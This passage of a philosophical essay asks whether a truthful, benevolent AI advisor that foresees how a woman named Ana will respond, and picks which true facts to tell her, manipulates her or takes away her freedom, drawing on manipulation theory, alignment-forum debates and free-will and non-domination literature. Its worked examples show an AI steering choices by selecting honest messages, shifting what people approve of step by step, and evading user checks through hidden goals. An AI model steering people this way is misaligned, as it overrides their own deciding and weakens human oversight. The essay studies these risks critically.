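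The effect fades, which is reassuring for elections and public opinion, where a view has to last, but less so for a single decision. The people who gave more to Save the Children had no lasting change in attitude, but the charity kept the money. Ana has to decide by the end of the month, and once her family has sold the farm, feeling differently in the spring won't undo the sale. An advisor she consults regularly could also repeat its case before the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things researchers still need to test.

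Even if there were a firm limit on how persuasive an advisor could be, it could still gain control because people trust its record. Drivers follow directions without checking them because the directions have usually been right, even though no one has argued for each turn. If people will follow most of a chatbot's advice after 20 minutes, with no record of success to judge it by, an advisor that is nearly always right may seldom have to argue for its advice.

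## Where informing ends and manipulating begins

A doctor may know that a patient will agree to surgery once she hears the truth about her tumour, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation to tell her. If the advisor influences Ana in the same way, her choice may be as free as the patient's, however predictable it is and however much she trusts the advisor's record. So it matters whether anyone can explain how informing people differs from manipulating them.

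Most people who have tried to distinguish informing from manipulating had liars, advertisers and salesmen in mind. Ana's advisor is a harder case because it says only true things and wants her life to go well.

### Tactics that need no lies

In *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Noggle imagines that Irving wants to stop Tonya from carrying out a plan. Irving could nag her, sulk, or dwell on what frightens her about it. He could also make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his advice. None of these tactics strictly requires a false statement.

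Ana's advisor could make her doubt her judgment just by truthfully telling her how much more often it is right than she is. Noggle notes that people call it gaslighting when Irving makes Tonya doubt hers. Ana's doubts would be justified, whereas Tonya's judgment is presumably sound. But both women end up relying on someone else's advice, so the result alone doesn't show which case is manipulation.

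*Manipulation and Influence*, a thesis on how to define manipulation, discusses three families of definition. In one, manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, as subliminal advertising is supposed to do. Most of what the advisor does would not count as manipulation under this definition, since it gives Ana facts and she reasons about them. But manipulators often depend on people's reasoning. Suppose the advisor mentions that Ana's future manager also grew up on a farm. She infers that he would understand her and finds the job more attractive. Her inference is sensible and the fact is true, but the advisor mentioned it because it knew she would make that inference.

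This definition handles the effects of presentation order better. If Ana keeps the farm because she heard about her grandfather's well last, her reasoning had little to do with her choice. But some fact has to come last in any message. If every effect of order were manipulation, nobody could speak without manipulating, and the advisor's alphabetical list would be as bad as one it arranged to keep her at home.

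A second family of accounts treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk calls this view the most influential one, though he rejects it. A trickster tries to get people to violate what the trickster thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. For example, Ana has hardly thought about the farm's debts, and the advisor could frighten her by describing a neighbour's bankruptcy in detail. The advisor may raise her fear to the level it thinks the debts deserve, but raising it further would be trickery, even if every detail were true.

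So a truthful advisor can still manipulate, and a benevolent one has a rule it could follow to avoid doing so. But the norms may not settle Ana's question. She could reasonably care more about her parents or more about her work. An advisor that moves her from one of these attitudes to the other doesn't make her violate any norm, but it does decide where she will live. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) describes manipulation as getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do, but this doesn't help either, because Ana has no settled inclination.

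The remaining family of accounts identifies manipulation with pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. The advisor exerts little such pressure, because it has no friendship to withdraw and Ana can end the conversation. If it tells her that her parents will be disappointed, it reports a pressure that was already there. It could still wear her down by raising the farm at every opportunity, but it would rarely need to repeat itself if it can foresee her response.

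### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They think its deeper harm is to people's autonomy, beyond any money it costs them. Their examples in *Online Manipulation* (2019) include advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and psychological profiling of voters.

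Ana's advisor partly controls whether its influence is covert. It could tell her that she will probably leave if it describes the job first and stay if it describes the farm first, and that it started with the job because it expects her to be happier abroad. Its influence would then be open, and she might discount what it said or ask to hear the facts in another order.

But being open with Ana doesn't stop the advisor from selecting the outcome, because it can also foresee how she will respond to the disclosure. And if manipulation has to be covert, the lenient aptitude test isn't manipulation, because Ana knew exactly how it worked and why the advisor had chosen it.

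Requiring the advisor to disclose its reason for every word would go too far in the other direction. A friend who gives the good news before the bad rarely explains why. The advisor would never finish, because it would have to explain the wording of each disclosure too.

### Careless influence

Klenk proposed a different account in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022). He thinks manipulators aim to get people to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons for it. They choose the method because it works, though it may also happen to show people good reasons. They may not want to deceive or harm anyone.

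This definition applies to benevolent advisors more directly than those based on trickery and pressure. An advisor may care deeply about how Ana's life goes without caring whether she understands her choice. If it mentions the well last because that will keep her at home, where it expects her to be happy, it is careless in Klenk's sense. An advisor that mentions the well because Ana has forgotten how much it meant to her is not careless, even if it uses the same words. To tell the two apart, someone would have to find out how the advisor chose its message.

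An advisor that is as careful as Klenk could ask could still select the outcome. Suppose it starts with the 720 messages counted earlier and keeps only the 30 that show Ana her reasons as well as possible. If each of the 30 independently has a 10% chance of leading her to go abroad, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Since all 30 show her reasons equally well, the advisor can choose among them based on the decision it wants her to make.

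Messages that all reveal a person's reasons well would probably lead to the same choice more often than this, because they would include the same considerations. If Ana's reasons clearly favour one choice, all 30 messages might lead her to it. The advisor has the most room to steer her when her reasons are evenly balanced. Judged by those reasons alone, that is also when she has the least to lose if it chooses for her.

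### Four marks, and the question of harm

Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger approached the problem from machine learning in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They wanted to describe systems that nobody designed to manipulate, such as a recommendation algorithm that learns to change what its users like. They found that definitions of manipulation turn on four things:

- Incentive: the system would do better by its own objective if it changed the person.
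- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning to bring about that change.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of the influence or of how it works.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

Their own definition uses the first three. A system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, and does so intentionally and covertly.

An advisor that cares how Ana's life goes has such an incentive whenever her choice affects her life. If it also steers her without telling her, it is manipulative by this definition, however good the result. If the definition required harm, almost no competent, benevolent advisor would count as manipulative.

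Readers of *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* disagreed about whether manipulation must cause harm to be bad. One wrote that it is bad when it harms people and good when it helps them decide better, and that people already hire psychotherapists, fitness instructors and teachers to manipulate them into improving. Another pointed out that some people object even to nudges (small changes in how options appear, meant to encourage better choices).

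People who hire a fitness instructor have usually already decided to get fit, and the instructor gets them to act on that decision, whereas Ana has asked for help with choosing. It is also hard to say what would count as harming her. If she would come to endorse either life, neither choice clearly leaves her worse off, so under a definition of manipulation that required harm, the advisor could pick for her.

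### Reasons that come too soon

Suppose the advisor openly gives Ana good arguments for going abroad, and gives them because they are good. The philosopher George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that this could still be a related kind of wrong, because offering someone reasons for her own good can be paternalistic. It can be so when it comes from distrust of her ability to find or weigh those reasons and intrudes on her chance to do so herself, even though rational persuasion is usually seen as the respectful alternative to forcing or tricking people for their own good.

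Advice can be intrusive partly because it comes too early. If Ana asks about the exchange rate and the advisor gives her a complete case for emigrating, she can no longer find out what she would have thought of on her own. She may agree with every step and still feel that the advisor has taken that chance from her.

The advisor really is the better judge, so its distrust is accurate, but acting on it can still be disrespectful. Parents often know the answer to their child's homework, and it isn't respectful to call it out while the child is still working. Ana's request for help is a stronger defence against Tsai's objection, because she can hardly complain that the advisor intruded if she asked what it thought. His argument supports waiting until she has had time to think, which the advisor could easily do for a week or two. It doesn't show that the advisor controls her, because someone who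 couldn't foresee her response could be just as paternalistic.

### Blue shoes

AI researchers want tests they could in principle build into a system. Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give AI systems safe motives, reviews several in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) and finds that none solves his problem. Most compare what happened with what would have happened if something had been different.

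A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested a shoe-buying test, under which an adviser has probably manipulated a shopper if the shopper would have ended up with blue shoes whatever they wanted beforehand. The table shows what a shopper who needs shoes today would buy in four situations.

| Wanted beforehand | Adviser describes a full stock | Adviser pushes blue | Only blue is in stock, and adviser says so | Adviser pushes blue only on the undecided |
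| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Black | Black | Blue | Blue | Black |
| Red | Red | Blue | Blue | Red |
| Undecided | Any colour | Blue | Blue | Blue |

The test correctly distinguishes an adviser who describes a full stock of shoes from one who pushes the blue pairs. But another reader objected that "We only have blue shoes in stock" might be true. An adviser who truthfully says this gets the same results as one who pushes blue shoes, so the test doesn't distinguish honest bad news from manipulation.

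We could repair the test by changing the facts too. If black shoes arrive, the honest adviser's customers will start buying them, while the other adviser's customers will still buy blue. But "only blue is in stock" can be true but misleading, for example if the shop next door has black shoes and the adviser doesn't mention it. Whoever runs the test has to decide which facts to change, including facts the adviser left out.

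The last column is closest to Ana's situation. Shoppers who know what they want get it, so the outcome does vary with their wishes. The adviser chooses only for those who haven't decided. Similarly, an adviser could respect Ana's choice if she had firmly decided to stay or go, and determine it if she hadn't.

It is also unclear how much the outcome has to vary. One commenter on Byrnes's essay imagines an AI that wants a future full of pink ponies. It might talk people into either pink ponies or magenta mermaids, depending on which they seem to prefer. The result depends on the person, but only a little. If Ana could have wanted any of a hundred lives, and the advisor always led her to one of two, the advisor would still pass a test that required only some variation.

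### Ana without the advisor

Max Harms proposed a different comparison in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024). He would penalize an AI for making a person's values differ from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He offered this as a stopgap because he didn't know how to separate good influence from bad. He conceded that the penalty would discourage an AI from talking about the history of philosophy, since that might lead people to change their values in ways they would welcome.

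Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant ultimate values, not plans. The AI is allowed to tell someone that a store is closed, since this changes only their plan to go there. But it must not change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection.

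The distinction works well for some of the facts Ana needs. If the advisor tells her the employer has cancelled the post, she will change her plans without changing what she values. But she hasn't ranked her parents' wishes against her own work, so a fact about either may help form that ranking. She might not discover how much the farm matters to her until she hears about the well.

The comparison also favours whatever would have influenced Ana without the advisor. Under Harms's rule, the advisor would have to avoid disturbing the effect of her parents' evening remarks about the farm. It might even have to steer her, using the exception Harms allows for a story that brings a person's values back towards where they would have been. If an hour of discussing the job made Ana care more about her career, the advisor would have a reason to tell her something moving about the farm.

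### Ana after endless reflection

Byrnes also considers comparing people with idealised versions of themselves who have unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. An AI would be counselling people if it moved them towards what their idealised selves would conclude, and manipulating them if it moved them away. Under this test, an AI could teach people the history of philosophy. It could also tell them stories about pigs if reflection would have led them to the same concern.

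He has several doubts about this. A person might go mad with infinite time to think, different people's reflection might not lead to true beliefs, and there may be no single conclusion to find. Ana might reach one conclusion if she started from her memories of the farm and another if she started from her training. Another problem is that the test depends only on what a person ends up choosing. If Ana's idealised self would go abroad, an advisor could frighten her into going and count this as counsel.

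A proposal from the Alignment Research Center is meant to address the problem that an influenced person may approve of the influence. As one commenter on Byrnes's essay understands it, an AI would do something only if the person's possible future selves approved on the whole, including the selves who would exist if the AI had done something else. Suppose an advertisement could turn anyone into a paperclip fanatic. The fanatic would approve of having seen it, but the many future selves who never saw it would be horrified, so the AI wouldn't show it.

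In the commenter's numerical example, an AI can offer someone a series of experiences, each of which shifts how much they care for cats compared with dogs. The first shifts this attitude by 1/2 in either direction, the next by 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. An AI that always pushed in the same direction would shift the attitude by almost 1 in total. Averaging over every possible series brings the attitude back to where it began, so the AI has little room to impose its own preference.

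The average depends on how much weight each possible future gets. If one powerful experience could make a person prefer cats, and none could make them prefer dogs, giving equal weight to the futures with and without that experience would move them halfway towards preferring cats. The proposal doesn't establish that equal weights are right. It also doesn't resolve Ana's case if her future selves divide evenly, with the farmer glad that she stayed and the emigrant glad that she left.

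### Whether she can still reach her goals

Alex Turner's *Non-Obstruction* (2020) calls an AI non-obstructive if, for every goal in a range that a person might have, the person would do at least as well with the AI switched on as with it switched off. The test doesn't depend on which goal the person has or ought to have. An AI that led Ana abroad whatever her goal would fail, because if she had wanted to farm, she would have done better without it.

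This avoids having to guess what she really wants, but it also permits a great deal of control. Ana would do better at any goal with such an accurate advisor switched on, even if she had stopped thinking about its answers. A definition of manipulation based on a similar measure would have the same problem. A reader of Armstrong's essay noted that it would let an AI manipulate people into having what they want.

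The condition also covers only how well a person with a given goal would do. Ana may be well served whichever goal she ends up with, even if the advisor affects which one it is. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) defines a person's freedom as everything that person could do or be with the resources available. The order of the facts wouldn't change Ana's freedom under this definition either, since she could still take either path. The paper treats paternalism, deception and domination as separate moral failures, which seems sensible because counting open options won't detect them all.

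### Byrnes's argument that there is nothing to find

Byrnes thinks these tests keep failing because people understand manipulation through a mistaken picture of free will. He thinks no exact definition of manipulation will match that picture, because nothing in the world does.

Byrnes starts from people's habit of treating their feelings as properties of things. People feel disgusted by a diaper and conclude that diapers are gross. When someone's behaviour surprises them, they come to think of that person as unpredictable by nature, not just hard for them to predict. They notice that the surprising behaviour still tends to reach certain results, and say the person wants those results. They then imagine a self that has these wants and is the ultimate origin of its own choices. When they see a cause behind a choice, it feels like an intrusion. Byrnes says he might see himself as somewhat "puppeteered"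 by the hormone that an empty stomach releases.

On this view, we determine whether someone was manipulated by tracing their action back to the person whose will started it. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the action started with Bob, who used you as his instrument. If he tells you the truth and you press it, the action started with you.

Even people's deepest desires have causes in their biology, upbringing and circumstances, and other people are among those causes. This hardly threatens the distinction between informing and manipulating as long as nobody can trace the causes very far. But Byrnes argues that the better you can model people, the less sense it makes to ask whether they are acting from their own will or whether you are manipulating them. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether the rocks are expressing themselves. Byrnes suspects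 that increasingly capable AI systems will come to see people similarly, as things that respond predictably to whatever happens to them.

Byrnes adds that people choose their word for an influence partly by whether they approve of it, calling it counsel or inspiration if they like it and manipulation if they don't. People who become good at influencing others generally keep doing it and use the kinder word. His example is the famous guide *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, whose title uses "influence" rather than "manipulate".

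Byrnes doesn't assume the AI is benevolent. He worries about a system that wants a particular future and also wants to avoid manipulating people. It might change what people approve of, step by step, until they accept that future, and it might regard each step as helpful advice. He presents his conclusion as a current guess, and he is mainly looking for a concept precise enough to build into an AI that works somewhat like a human brain. People could recognize manipulation without such a concept.

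Byrnes also considers the reply that people manage well with mistaken intuitions. The moon seems to follow you when you walk at night, and NASA's engineers can have this impression and still do their jobs, but they don't use it to calculate trajectories. Byrnes fears that an AI which understood people well would likewise stop using the intuitive idea of free will when it planned what to say to them.

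I think this is a good argument against defining manipulation by where a decision originated. It is weaker against definitions based on how the advisor chooses its words. Even if the advisor can trace every cause of Ana's decision, there is still a fact about whether it mentioned the well because it would show her a reason or only because it would keep her at home. One commenter similarly describes deception without mentioning free will. One party gives another false or partial information, and the second party acts on the resulting mistake in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes agrees that particular examples needn't mention free will. But the commenter's description doesn't cover an advisor that leaves Ana with no false beliefs and acts for her good.

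### Wentworth's reply from the parts of a mind

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect that an exact concept exists even though nobody has found it. He assumes that a generally intelligent mind solves hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones and assigning these to different parts of itself. A part could often do better on its own problem by taking over other parts, but if the parts did this all the time, the mind could never carry out a complicated plan. Since capable minds exist, their parts must have some way to influence one another without manipulating one another. A superintelligence would need this too, so understanding minds well would not make the concept disappear.

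Byrnes tested the idea with the example of someone who has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater and wants to look nice that evening. The hottest dryer setting would dry it in time but shrink it. Whatever part of the mind handles drying doesn't delete the wish to look nice. Byrnes thinks this is because minds don't really have separate parts, so the person keeps the evening in mind while thinking about the dryer. Wentworth answered that the drying part would have no reason to delete the wish, but might draw attention away from it. He added that people often get so absorbed in a small task that they forget what it was for.

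A better example, from another commenter, is someone who needs to remember to buy food. They might tie a string around a finger to influence their own later thoughts, but they don't consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. People seem to need no theory of free will to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of managing their own minds.

Wentworth calls his argument frustratingly non-constructive because it gives no hint of what the concept is. The argument also may not apply to Ana. The parts of a mind serve the same person, and that person's larger plan determines which influences between them are legitimate. Remembering the string is acceptable because it helps with what the person wanted overall. Ana is deciding what her larger plan should be, so she and the advisor can't use that plan to judge whether the advisor's influence is legitimate.

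### A vague line with clear cases on both sides

Other commenters thought Byrnes was asking for too much precision. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, telling Ana that the employer has cancelled the post is clearly informing her, while waking her at three in the morning on the last day with true stories of emigrants who died alone is clearly manipulation.

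One commenter suggested that consent produces clear cases too. People who go to a therapist or a life coach agree to be influenced, so what might have been manipulation becomes help. Another replied that a fair number of these people later feel manipulated. When they consented, they were predicting that they would be glad of the changes, and they could be wrong.

Someone else proposed requiring consent only when the advisor would change what people want. When it is helping them predict what will happen, honesty is enough. If it could make them enjoy salads more than they now enjoy burgers, it should ask first, even if they would probably agree. In Ana's case, the advisor could freely describe the farm's accounts but would have to ask before saying anything likely to change how much she cares about the farm, so she could at least refuse. This proposal has the same difficulty Harms faced, because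 a single fact can both help someone predict what will happen and change what they want.

People could also decide for themselves, case by case, what counts as manipulation. A commenter who favours this would tell an AI to report anything its user might consider manipulative, and then let the user object. A critic replied that an AI with its own goals could arrange matters so that the user never asked the right question or never minded the answer. That is a serious problem if the AI has secret goals. A benevolent and truthful advisor would have none, so its reports would be useful, but the user would still be judging them by standards that their conversations had shaped.

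Recognizing clear cases of manipulation is enough for most human advice, because friends seldom know which of their sentences will work and rarely come near the line between informing and manipulating on purpose. But if an advisor compares hundreds of honest messages, rejects only the clearly manipulative ones, and picks whichever best achieves what it wants for Ana, it will often choose a message close to the line, because the most effective remaining messages are likely to be there. It could keep well away from the line, but it would then sometimes leave out a fact that she would have wanted to hear.

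## Whether a choice that was foreseen and selected can be free

Ana has taken the job abroad. Before she decided, the advisor told her three things: the job would use everything she had trained for, the farm needed a new barn and could not pay for one, and her parents could live comfortably on the money from selling it. All three were true, and few people would call mentioning them manipulation. She thought them over, agreed that they mattered, and would still accept them as her reasons if she learned why the advisor had picked them. It picked them because it foresaw that they would lead her to go abroad, where it expected her to be happier. If it had reminded her of her grandfather's well instead, she would have stayed, also for reasons she accepts.

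Whether she chose freely depends partly on what people object to in this story. They might object that the advisor knew what she would do, selected the outcome, had so much power over her, or left her too little to do for herself.

### Being predictable

Determinism is the view that the distant past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens afterwards. Compatibilists think that people can act freely, and can deserve praise or blame, even if determinism is true. If it is true, anyone who knew all the facts about the past and all the laws could in principle predict every choice, so compatibilists must accept that a predictable choice can be free. Everyday life seems to support them. Ana's mother knows her character well enough to predict that she won't steal from the neighbours, and that doesn't make Ana any less free.

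Compatibilists care instead about how someone reaches a decision. *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (McKenna, 2014) describes four conditions that different compatibilists have proposed, and Ana meets all of them. She acts in character and without an irresistible desire, wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and can regulate her behaviour by moral reasons.

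The physicist Donald MacKay tried to defend a stronger claim, that a person making a choice isn't bound to accept a prediction of it, even if that person's brain is a mechanism. *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay 1960) imagines a scientist who can observe everything in your brain and writes down what it is about to do. If the note is about your breathing, reading it may make you breathe faster, but the scientist can allow for this and write a description that will be accurate once you have read it. MacKay argues that this can't work for the part of the brain that takes in the note. To describe that part correctly, the scientist would have to describe it as already changed by a note you haven't read yet. Believing the note would make it out of date, so you would be wrong to believe it.

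MacKay's note describes a state of the brain. The advisor only needs to forecast which of two things Ana will do, and it can sometimes find a forecast that stays correct after she hears it. This depends on how she would respond to each announcement:

| If told "you will stay" | If told "you will leave" | Announcements that would come true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She stays | She stays | "You will stay" |
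| She leaves | She leaves | "You will leave" |
| She stays | She leaves | Either |
| She leaves | She stays | Neither |

Only a contrary Ana, in the last row, makes every announcement false. If whichever announcement the advisor made would come true, the advisor can use the forecast to select the outcome, as with any other message. Ana still doesn't have to accept the forecast. If she would leave if she believed "you will leave" and stay if she doubted it, doubting it would not be a mistake, because her doubt would make it false.

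However, the advisor doesn't have to announce its prediction. MacKay allows that the scientist's description may be valid for the scientist, as long as he keeps it to himself. The advisor's private table of messages and responses is a prediction of this kind. MacKay's argument gives Ana a good reason not to regard her decision as already made while she is making it, but the advisor can still choose a message for its predicted effect.

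### Selection by somebody else

Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example has persuaded many philosophers that a person can be responsible for a choice even if a planner in the background would have prevented any other. Jones shoots Smith for reasons of his own. Black wants Jones to do this and has secretly arranged to manipulate him if he is about to do anything else, but Black never has to intervene. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems fully responsible for it.

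Ana would be like Jones if she had been going abroad anyway and the advisor had only kept a message ready in case she wavered. But her advisor did intervene, so Frankfurt's example does not settle her case. Derk Pereboom's argument against compatibilism is about planners who do intervene. It uses four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In each one, he meets all four of the compatibilist conditions:

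- Neuroscientists produce his reasoning from moment to moment by something like radio control.
- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and have left him alone since.
- His family and community trained him to reason this way before he was old enough to resist.
- He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom expects us to judge that the radio-controlled Plum is not responsible. He finds no relevant difference between any two consecutive stories, so he concludes that the ordinary Plum is not responsible either.

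In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, the planning happens before the person exists. A goddess in a deterministic world assembles a fertilised egg in a particular way because she has worked out that the adult it becomes will perform a certain act thirty years later. He grows up normally, decides for himself, and does what she planned. McKenna doubts that this differs much from Pereboom's cases, since designing someone to do something looks like very early manipulation.

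Ana's advisor did much less than any of these planners. It only chose which of her existing reasons she would think about that evening, and did not create her character or values. The radio-controlled Plum is an especially poor comparison. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) defends compatibilism by arguing that such control leaves him unable to act intentionally at all, whereas Ana plainly acts intentionally. Mele's goddess is a better comparison because, like the advisor, she arranges conditions to bring about a result she foresees and then lets the person reason normally.

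Compatibilists can answer in two ways. They can give a "soft-line" reply, accepting that the manipulated person is unfree and looking for a relevant difference between that person and everyone else. Or they can give a "hard-line" reply, accepting that there is no relevant difference and denying that the manipulated person is clearly unfree. McKenna generally prefers the hard line because a critic can usually rewrite the example to remove any difference the soft-liner finds. For instance, a soft-liner might say that Ana is unfree because she didn't know why the advisor had chosen those facts. A critic could then change the example so that the advisor tells her why, foreseeing that she will go anyway.

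In his own hard-line reply, McKenna goes through Pereboom's stories in reverse, starting with the ordinary Plum, who had a normal childhood and can feel guilt, resentment and gratitude. Someone with an open mind about determinism could not say that this Plum is clearly unfree. If there is no relevant difference between the stories, they cannot say it of the radio-controlled Plum either. So adding a planner should not change the verdict on someone whose reasoning is intact. McKenna claims only that nobody has shown Plum to be unfree, and he grants that Pereboom's examples give some support to the other side.

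Moore argues that the leading hard-line replies fail, partly because they rely so much on the agent's own perspective. That worry is reasonable in Ana's case, since the advisor also foresaw how the choice would look to her.

Neither McKenna's view nor Pereboom's gives Ana a reason to avoid the advisor. If McKenna is right, having an advisor select her reasons is no worse than getting them from her upbringing and chance. If Pereboom is right and determinism is true, she was unfree when she chose to go abroad, but she would have been just as unfree had she decided alone. We could blame the advisor only if we thought that ordinary choices are not determined, or that being steered by someone is worse than being moved by circumstances.

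Robert Kane thinks being steered by someone takes away a deeper kind of freedom. His example, which McKenna quotes, is the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, whose founder calls it the freest place on earth. Its members can do whatever they want, but their planners have conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. Kane says their wills are not their own because their planners created their purposes. The advisor did not create any of Ana's purposes, but it determined which of them came first by choosing the facts it gave her. Kane's objection therefore applies to how she ranks her purposes, but not to the purposes themselves.

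### The tutor and the kind master

In *Emile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau recommends something like Walden Two for a single child. He advises a tutor to let the boy always believe he is in charge, while the tutor really is. The tutor arranges the boy's work, games and surroundings so that the boy does only what he wants, and wants only what the tutor wants him to do. The tutor should foresee every step the boy takes and know what he will say before he opens his mouth. Rousseau writes approvingly that no subjection is so perfect as one that keeps the appearance of liberty.

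The tutor has good intentions. Rousseau thinks a child who constantly receives orders stops thinking, because someone else does it for him, whereas a child who seems to be his own master has to observe, predict and judge. So he expects hidden control to make the boy reason better. The philosophers Price and Vold are less comfortable with a similar arrangement for adults. They imagine superintelligent moral guides that restrict people so skilfully that nobody notices, and ask whether we want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo". But they don't think every lost freedom is worth regretting, since we are better off without the freedom to keep slaves.

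The pupil is unfree by the standard of non-domination, however well he reasons. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains that this standard concerns social freedom, which he separates from free will. Someone can therefore agree with McKenna about Ana's reasoning and still object to the advisor's power over her. Pettit compares a choice to a set of open doors. If a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will, you get through only because he lets you, even if he never shuts one. Frankfurt's Black is such a doorkeeper. Jones can be responsible for the shooting because of why he acted, while Black still dominates him because Black could have intervened.

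*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) states the condition more exactly. You are free to do something or not to the extent that no one else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in your choice. Its examples include slavery in the American South and marriage in the nineteenth century. Some masters and husbands were kind and had no wish to interfere, but their slaves and wives could do as they liked only while that kindness lasted. These slaves and wives were better off than those of cruel men, but just as dominated. In the same way, the advisor's benevolence cannot make Ana free.

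### Whether truthful advice can dominate

Ana might reply that the advisor can't interfere with her, because it can only tell her things. Pettit recognises three ways of hindering a choice: removing an option, changing it by attaching a penalty, or misrepresenting it. The advisor can neither remove the farm nor penalise her for choosing it. Misrepresentation includes both lying and manipulating how a person perceives or understands an option. The three facts gave Ana a fair picture of the job and the farm, so the advisor probably didn't interfere when it told her those facts.

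The advisor could still have interfered, however, by choosing an honest reply that left out enough to give Ana a false impression of the farm. If nobody would have noticed or stopped this, it had an uncontrolled ability to interfere in her choice, and so it dominated her even though everything it actually said was fair. Its refusal to lie makes little difference if it could start lying whenever it chose. If engineers had made it unable to lie, and outsiders could confirm this, Ana would be safer, but it could still mislead her by omission.

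London and Heidari define domination in a way that is more favorable to the advisor. For them, someone who dominates you shapes your conduct to advance their own goals, without regard for your idea of a good life, while someone who supports your ability to live by that idea is assisting you. By this definition a benevolent advisor assists Ana, but so might a benevolent slave owner, which is the result Pettit wants to avoid. The definition also assumes that Ana has an idea of a good life for the advisor to serve, and hers did not yet determine which life to choose.

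Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that algorithms have no will and so cannot be dominating agents. This is plausible for a program that applies fixed rules to loan applications, but less so for an advisor that compares hundreds of messages and sends the one that best achieves its aim for Ana. Sparks and Jayaram also accept that an algorithm can transmit its creators' will, so whoever owns the advisor could dominate her through it.

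### Exit, rivals and impossible demands

Unlike a slave with a master, Ana can stop listening to the advisor at any time. How much this protects her depends on what she would lose by stopping. Lovett and Pettit point out that employers who refused to hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands. Likewise, a neighbour who follows an advisor and outbids Ana for a field makes it harder for her to manage without an advisor. She also has to stop in time, because she will still know about the barn if she leaves after hearing about it, and an advisor that can foresee when she will leave can mention it before then.

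A rival advisor could tell Ana what her own advisor had left out. Her advisor could then no longer count on misleading her by choosing which facts to present, and the check would come from outside it, as republican theories of freedom require. But if the rival speaks last and can foresee her response, it may gain the power to choose the outcome. To prevent this, Ana could let each advisor answer the other until neither had anything to add. Even then, two advisors with the same view of her good might leave out the same facts.

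Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that checks like these can work across a very large gap in intelligence. He is writing about a superintelligence with binding authority over people, which Ana's advisor lacks. He argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. For example, people can contest a ruler's power only if they can tell when it is being used arbitrarily. A right to overrule the machine would be of little use if only someone as capable as the machine could exercise it properly. Ana has the same difficulty with her right to ignore advice, because she can't tell a fair selection of facts from a slanted one. Rost thinks a permanent gap of this kind calls for new moral theory, not just better institutions.

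Non-domination may be impossible even among human beings, as Thomas Simpson argued in 2017. For a state not to dominate its citizens, the people must be able to control it, as a last resort by joining together to resist it. The people have not yet joined together, so republicans have to count the power that groups would have if they formed. But then republicans must also count the power of Ana's neighbours, who could join together and overpower her even if the law forbade it. Only the neighbours' self-restraint protects her. Republicans don't accept a powerful party's self-restraint as protection, so on their own account nobody would ever be free.

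Lovett and Pettit think this argument fails. They agree that total protection is impossible, but say that people need enough protection to look others in the eye without fear or deference caused by the others' power to interfere. Under this "eyeball test", Ana's mother doesn't necessarily dominate her, even though she too could sway Ana with a well-chosen memory. She can't do it reliably, and Ana knows her well enough to resist.

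Ana defers to the advisor mostly because it is nearly always right, and the test permits deference to knowledge. She would fail the test only if she also had reason to be wary of what the advisor, or its owner, could do to her choices. She has such a reason as long as nobody can check how the advisor selects its messages, and that reason becomes stronger the more she trusts it.

### Being helped too much

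Even if outsiders checked everything the advisor said, Ana could still complain that it had done too much of her living for her. Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* is about this complaint. Human helpers cannot foresee very much, so they always leave people something to achieve by themselves. He thinks a much more intelligent helper creates two dangers. Its help may be so strong that what happens no longer depends on the person's own choices, or so reliable that the person stops trying, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do.

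In Yudkowsky's example, an AI wants someone to have at least a million dollars. It foresees that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. She seems to have made 99.975% of the money herself. But if it had foreseen that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. He compares this with an AI that gives her a million dollars whatever she does.

| What the AI does | Her total if she earns $999,750 | Her total if she earns nothing | Difference her work makes |
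| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tops her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives her $1,000,000 in any case | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

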